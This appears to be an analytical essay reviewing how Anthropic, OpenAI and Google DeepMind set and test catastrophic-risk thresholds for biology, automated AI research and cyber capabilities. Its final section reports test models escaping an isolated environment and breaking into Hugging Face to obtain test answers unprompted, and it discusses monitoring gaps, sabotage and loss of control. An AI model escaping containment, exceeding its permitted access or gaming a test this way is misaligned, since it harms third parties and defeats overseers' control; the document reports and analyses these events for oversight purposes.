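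These ratios compare scores for written plans, and nobody knows how those scores translate into chances of success. Every participant in the Opus 4 group still submitted a plan with what Anthropic calls critical failures. If a plan with a critical failure can't work, the chance of success may have been close to zero with or without the model, even if it greatly improved the plans.

A threshold stated as a ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group scores. With controls at 25%, a score of 70% gives a ratio of 2.8, which meets the threshold, and a perfect score would give 4. If the controls had scored 40%, a perfect score would have given only 2.5, so no model could have crossed the threshold.

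Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards for Opus 4 anyway. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in the same month, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if testing could not show that the model was sufficiently below it. Anthropic was comfortable ruling the threshold out for Sonnet 4, but no longer for Opus 4. Other evidence was consistent with the trial. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models, and judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but still made errors that would stop many attackers.

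The rule suits a harm of this kind because a missed warning might lead to millions of deaths, while a false alarm costs money and annoys users. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. The rule also makes a rough test more useful, because the test no longer has to establish exactly how dangerous a model is.

False alarms can also harm people. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Researchers who could not use the model in the meantime may have lost time on vaccines or treatments, and the expected-harm formula has no term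 for that loss.

The rule also affected which models were tested. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has applied the stronger safeguards to every model of similar or greater general ability, and it reserves expensive uplift trials for weaker models, when it is unclear whether they need those safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, it reported the trial result for Opus 4. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, since another trial wouldn't have changed the decision to apply the safeguards. Without that trial, though, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how much uplift the newer models would give.

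### Written tests and the laboratory

Question tests are much cheaper than trials. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test of practical virology from the biosecurity group SecureBio that includes images. Human experts average 22.1% on it. In Anthropic's February report, models under its baseline safeguards scored up to 39.7%, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. In May 2026, Anthropic reported 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

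Anthropic calls a score notable if it matches the expert average, but every model it reports on scores higher, including some it considers safe enough for baseline safeguards. It now reports the scores mainly to show the trend. Evidently Anthropic does not think that outscoring virologists on virology questions makes a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

One reason for doubt is that question tests leave out the user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of novices working at a computer. They worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, some for up to 13 hours, with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. Models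 working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not get the best out of the models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reports a trial carried out in a laboratory rather than on a computer. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together served as a safer model of making a virus, and had to work out for themselves how to do them. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

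The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, but so few people succeeded that this estimate is very imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

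Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters also expected a large gap. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

The secondary results, however, lean toward a benefit from AI. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step. After seeing that successes were scarce, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, mostly with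 getting started.

The trial also omitted parts of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials, build a facility or join the tasks into one project. On the other hand, models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. (The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but no authority over the design.)

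So uplift was about 4.2 times on computer tasks and 1.4 times in the laboratory. The two ranges don't quite overlap, although they describe different tasks and different people. Part of the gap may come from tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Ho and Berg had already objected, in a 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI that Hong and colleagues cite, that the standard tests don't capture hands-on skill or whether the work is feasible in practice. The gap may also exist partly because novices can't tell wrong answers from right ones. On one task the models often gave incorrect advice about materials, and participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right things.

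Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessors overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier, which creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. We can't infer from one success how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is different from making a pathogen. But the laboratory trial, published later, gives their argument some support. Growing cells was expected to be hard without a mentor, yet 55% of the participants who had only the internet managed it. The later tasks were much harder than expected, so tacit knowledge may be a serious obstacle for some tasks and a trivial one for others.

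### Why use a proxy at all?

Companies can't measure the harm itself, though critics of these tests sometimes write as if they could and have chosen not to. Anthropic explains that staff have to test models on tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, because the real tasks would be dangerous to carry out. OpenAI says that past experience is a good guide to existing risks, but that significant safeguards may be necessary against "harms that have never been realized".

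Waiting for real-world data would not help much either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mass-casualty biological attack happened once every 50 years on average, and AI raised the rate to once every 25. Distinguishing the new rate from bad luck would take many decades and several attacks. If the goal is to prevent every such attack, a proxy is the only evidence available in time to act on.

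This argument is a sound reason to use some proxy, but not to prefer one proxy to another. Companies can check simpler proxies against more realistic ones, as the laboratory trial did. The trial suggests that written tests overstate how much models help novices. That error is tolerable under a "cannot rule out" rule, because it leads companies to add safeguards too early rather than too late. The findings are less reassuring about the expert team, whose members already have the skills the novices lacked and may mostly need good written advice.

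### The May 2026 change

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for this second kind of attacker applied to state weapons programs. Its replacement no longer mentioned states, and Anthropic changed the wording again on May 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the May wording.

| | Before May 26, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers | Substitutes for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier |
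| Who the attacker is | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Compared with what | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic said it made the change to track its threat model better, and there is a case for it. "Significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify, whereas the new wording specifies what Anthropic believes is holding such teams back. If Anthropic is right about the bottleneck, a model that speeds up only the other parts of the work will do little to improve their chance of success.

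In its system card for Opus 4.8, the report published with the model, Anthropic described the change as a clarification of what it had always meant. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls it "another weakening" of the policy because no other kind of help counts any longer, based on the unproven assumption that top specialists are the only bottleneck. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, on the same forum, also describes it as a revision that raises the threshold.

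The first review slightly overstates the change by calling the new threshold "strictly harder". In one respect it is easier to cross, because the weapon now has to match COVID-19, where before it had to be far worse. But the critics seem right that the main change made the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic responds that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold also place them below the new one, but we would expect that if the new threshold were higher. To show that it only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would also have to show that any model below the new threshold would have been below the old one.

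The rewording may have changed the result for the next release. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the wording of the old threshold. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed that threshold depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could be, which is not clear from Anthropic's statement.

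### The newest system cards and the release decision

Testing whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist is harder than testing whether it can answer questions. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours with the model to work on proxy scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Experts graded their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in the time allowed without the model.

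This is uplift in hours saved, which differs from a change in the chance of success. A team that arrives at an infeasible plan in two days rather than fifteen isn't obviously closer to a weapon, though it can try more plans. The participants' own opinions of whether AI helped deserve little weight. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

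Anthropic concluded that the model was strong at literature review and computation but poor at judging what was new or important, and that it did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2.8 for its novice trial in 2025, which was crude but let outsiders know in advance roughly what would count. Without a comparable figure here, outsiders can follow the trend but can't check the conclusion.

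The evidence also comes from few people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the previous model's card, in which Anthropic placed the model below the threshold for novel weapons "with some uncertainty". The review agrees with that judgment, but estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the key exercises, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of this part of the assessment.

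Under the 2025 rule, this kind of uncertainty would have counted as crossing the threshold. Anthropic no longer treats it that way for novel weapons, but the change makes less practical difference than it might seem. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* notes that Anthropic added protections against both known and novel weapons with Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model had reached only the threshold for known ones. Anthropic now decides how cautious to be case by case, which is more flexible than following a rule but also makes the caution easier to relax.

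A company can now give different users different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. In terms of the formula, Anthropic is trying to reduce the number of attackers who can use the model's full ability, because it can't easily reduce that ability without also hurting medical research.

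That works only if the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic first released a model with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million in all, until April 2026. The added risk may have been slight, because contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public. But no test of a model's ability would have revealed the lapse.

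## What do thresholds for autonomy and automated AI research measure?

The harms behind the thresholds for autonomy and automated research are harder to describe than a biological attack, and neither has yet happened on a catastrophic scale. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can't stop or correct the systems. The other is AI progress too fast for governments and safety researchers to keep up with. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress, at the current rate, in months.

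Anthropic worries about fast progress because the other threats in its policy, such as new biological weapons, could then all develop very quickly. Fast progress isn't harmful in itself, and some of it would be very welcome, for instance in medicine. The category therefore uses research ability as a proxy for the speed of progress, which is itself a proxy for harms that mostly have their own categories.

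### From self-copying to research speed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". Such a model could copy itself to other computers, get the money or computing power it needs to keep running, and work around obstacles. Of all the measures Anthropic has tried, this one looks most like the feared loss of control, because a model that can keep itself running is hard to switch off.

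In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint, at which staff would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that it had wanted "to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these abilities did not require the stronger safeguards at the level it first chose.

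The same update added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic's reasons were that such a model could bring advances faster than the company could evaluate them and might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields too. The update also dropped the requirement to use tests fixed in advance, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff would instead have to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold.

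In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and of the efficiency with which algorithms use it. A note from May 2025 shows that Anthropic's concern at the lower level was mainly AI sabotaging the company from inside, rather than the speed of research. That makes some sense, because an AI that does a researcher's job needs a researcher's access. But a test of junior research skills can't show whether a model would abuse that access. The current policy covers sabotage in its separate row for misaligned AI.

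Over three years, the measure moved from what a model might do to what a company might do. Staff can test whether a single model can copy itself, but they have to study their own company to find out whether AI is speeding up research. Anthropic revised the research threshold again in April and July 2026, and conceded in July that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

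The threshold in the 2026 policy formally covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the others. OpenAI's rule that a risk must be measurable similarly narrows what the company assesses.

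A company can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is substitution, in which Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which under the policy means within a factor of five.

The second route is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. This must also be twice the fastest rate it has seen without those contributions over at least three generations of models. Second, automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

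"Double the rate" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In the policy's example, a baseline year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so that effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. A second such year multiplies the result by nine again:

9 × 9 = 9² = 81

Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in a year. An 18-fold gain, twice the baseline gain, would require only about 1.3 times the baseline rate. More generally, if a baseline year multiplies effective scale by *g*, a year at *k* times the baseline rate multiplies it by *g* to the power *k*.

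The July revision made clear that AI does not cross Anthropic's threshold if it merely makes up for a slowdown. Suppose good ideas become scarcer, and people working without AI could achieve only a 3-fold gain in a year, but with AI's help they still achieve the usual 9-fold gain. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise be, since two years of 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants to catch the onset of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. If AI's help and the slowdown continued to offset each other, progress would stay at the old rate.

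This makes sense if the feared harm is excessive speed, because governments would have as much time as before, but it makes less sense for loss of control. In the example, AI would be contributing half of all progress, and people might understand correspondingly less about how the company's models were developed. Some of that risk falls under the row for misaligned AI, and the substitution route would catch the extreme case, but the doubling route would miss the example.

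### Asking the staff

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR reviewed the argument and found the survey almost useless for judging the overall risk, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and problems with how the questions were framed. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

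METR objected more broadly that the argument overlooked what could happen before full automation, because AI that can't replace a research team might still speed it up a great deal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that the risk report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but by then it had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

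One problem with surveys is that people can work faster without achieving more. A researcher who uses AI to finish ten small tasks that weren't worth doing before will report a large gain in speed, though the company may gain little. In a larger survey of its own, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work.

Timing people at work is more reliable but has become harder. In METR's early 2025 trial, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR (2026) says that developers are probably faster with AI now, but that its newer data are very weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on each task when they ran several AI agents at once.

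### Time horizons

The best-known measure of autonomous ability is the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and then tried AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of this general form:

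chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of one half.

The measure puts models from different years on one scale, in units that an executive can understand. But the units are easy to misread. A five-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labor the model can replace, not how long it can work alone, and the model usually does the work much faster (METR, 2026). The estimates are also rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

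The tasks limit what the measure can show about research. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* they are self-contained, well specified and have clear criteria for success. Much of a researcher's work is less defined, such as deciding which experiment is worth running or noticing when a good result answers the wrong question. A rising horizon shows that AI can do longer pieces of well-defined work, but that work may or may not be what limits a laboratory's progress.

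METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. It revised its method in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) to include more long tasks, but still regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

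### 1.97 against 2

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. Its next risk report, published in August 2026, covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, and its best tests had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish them. Whether the company had crossed the threshold now depended much more on the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, and that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

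The nonprofit METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw the private version of Anthropic's risk report and calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate would produce a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of two. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish these rates. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was also just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that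 the true figure exceeded two.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". That seems right, since "less than two" could also describe 1.1. Still, Anthropic's reading had some support. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

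An estimate this close to the threshold would have counted as crossing it under the "cannot rule out" rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The 2026 policy leaves more to judgment, which matters most for estimates very near the threshold.

### About twice as fast, with wide error bars

On the same day as the review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. It drew on around fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

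The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and that recent internal models raised that estimate. The table gives this and the other main estimates.

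| What someone estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Growth in AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, before METR added recent internal models | About 1.7 times |
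| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff's view of how much faster AI makes their own work | About 12 times |

The choice of method matters more than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look more impressive. In the policy's example, the range from 1.3 to 3 would mean a yearly gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold.

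METR's overall judgment also rests on evidence that readers can't see, so the width of the public estimates doesn't fully show how sure METR should be. Most of the team, but not all, reached the figure of about two.

It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration AI caused, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The cause appears to be the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for these models was roughly two to three times as fast as for others. A doubling of the pace therefore does not by itself show that AI is automating research, and Anthropic's policy is right to ask about the cause.

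*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change at Anthropic. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One told METR that people now try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

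### How can staff be 12 times faster and progress only twice as fast?

The 12-fold figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The figure doesn't necessarily conflict with a doubling, because according to the policy, doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to estimate the difference. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra starts from the fact that researchers improve only the algorithms, while growth in computing power comes from elsewhere. In the policy's example, if computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, the algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach an 81-fold gain. That would take three years at the old rate of 3-fold a year, so algorithmic progress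 has to run three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate.

Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas, and Cotra assumes that it matters as much as their labor:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the pace takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

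The result depends heavily on the square root. If labor mattered twice as much as computing power, tripling the pace would take only about five times the labor. Cotra stresses that the result is very uncertain, and the close match with the staff's own figure may be luck. But the calculation explains why surveys of individual speed are a poor guide to the threshold. On the same assumptions, AI that doubled everyone's effective labor would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth.

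### What Anthropic told investors

Cotra used METR's assessment and the policy's definition to conclude on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Within four days, Anthropic declared that it had, though on different grounds.

Anthropic did so in the filings for its initial public offering. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph. In the first, from October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and stated that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. In the second, from *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until afterward. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we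 expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows the second kind of finding because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

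That wording makes sense because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. A company that waits for proof will decide late. But a finding based on forecasts is much harder to check, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so an outsider who followed only those would have missed the finding.

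### OpenAI's and Google's versions

OpenAI's framework also measures both ability and pace. A model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can produce a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise had one level for a substantial acceleration over historical rates and another for AI that can fully automate a research team's work at comparable cost.

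The companies seem to share a threat model but respond at very different points. Progress at twice the old rate meets the pace condition in Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's measure for Critical requires five times the old rate. In the example from Anthropic's policy, five times the old rate would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year. The two thresholds aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI would halt development at Critical, while Anthropic attaches no such consequence to its threshold. OpenAI's High threshold comes earlier, but it describes how helpful a model is, so a company could reach it without its overall progress changing much.

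### Crossing the threshold while the harm is still distant

METR's review of the August risk report shows that a company may have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration while both it and its reviewer thought a catastrophe unlikely. A skeptic could conclude that the threshold measures the wrong thing.

These thresholds can be defended as early warnings, which are supposed to come before the harm. Companies need the warning because some safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's plans include security good enough to resist the world's best-resourced attackers, and records of all critical AI development that it can search for signs of sabotage.

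This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but an early warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act and people use that time well. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations often fail, and Cotra doesn't present this one as a firm forecast. But if it is even roughly right, Anthropic has months to finish projects that its own policy calls moonshots. Anthropic also admits that it has noticed acceleration late before, so a warning could come before the harm but well after the acceleration it is supposed to detect has begun.

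Crossing the threshold also doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop or delay anything. The policy sets out much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as a convincing argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay models that cross the threshold mainly in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause. In the November 10 filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

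The threshold also leaves out much of what would make fast progress dangerous. If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, safety researchers might keep pace even at double speed, though legislatures would not. A much smaller acceleration could be a serious problem if AI sped up only the work of making models more capable. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. Losing visibility in this way is close to the feared loss of control, and it could happen at any rate of progress.

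## Do cyber thresholds match the cyber harm that has been observed?

Cybersecurity is the only main risk category in which we can check whether the ability a company watches for is the one that does the damage. OpenAI's models crossed both of the company's cyber thresholds in 2026, and governments recorded a rise in attacks by people using AI that same year. In the other categories, nobody has carried out a catastrophic biological attack with AI's help, and Anthropic met its threshold for automated research while a catastrophe still seemed unlikely.

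Cyber tests are also better than biological tests, which have to use stand-ins. A company can let a model look for real flaws in a copy of real software, where an attack either works or fails. This removes much of the doubt about whether the tests measure the right ability, but it remains uncertain whether that ability tracks the harm.

### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

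A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks. A hardened system is one whose owners have taken extra steps to secure it. The second is that the model can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

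The High threshold mostly concerns the volume of attacks a model makes possible, while Critical mostly concerns how difficult and original the attacks are. Neither definition quantifies words like "many" or "hardened".

A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, not only before release. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

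### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Staff had been testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased prototype in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

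The recorded harm was small by the standards of a frontier safety framework, and OpenAI has reported nothing close to its own definition of severe harm. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on four other outside services, and a few more accounts during other tests, but by late July it had found no other break-in as serious. The incident matters mainly as evidence of what the models could do and how well OpenAI was controlling them.

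OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but it does not appear to have published a rating for the prototype. OpenAI said the prototype was a research model it never meant to release, and deactivated it after the incident. In late July, the company said it would consider the incident under its framework after finishing its review. It had also asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior.

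Some outside experts thought the models might already have reached Critical. Fortune (2026) quoted one as saying that if the incident didn't cross the line, OpenAI "needs to say much more" about how the threshold works. This view has some support, since the models had only the broad goal of solving the test, and OpenAI itself wrote that the incident showed advanced models could find novel ways to attack real systems. But it is debatable whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, and a single break-in can't show that a model could attack "many" such systems. On a fair reading, a model could apparently help break into a real company without instructions to do so and still be rated High.

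OpenAI has given two reasons why its safeguards didn't stop the models. It had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity, because they would have hidden how capable the models were, and its monitoring was incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated on monitoring models in internal use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

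OpenAI was also slow to notice the break-in, learning of it about a week later, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs, some of them weeks earlier, that its models were escaping from test environments.

This exposes a circular problem in the five steps from harm to decision. Evaluating a sufficiently capable model is dangerous, so the company needs good safeguards before it has the result that would show it needs them. OpenAI had relied on a guess about the model's capability, and the guess was too low. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests showed the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. That is reassuring about the products, but it doesn't make a test safer if the test requires switching those safeguards off.

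### Astra crosses the threshold

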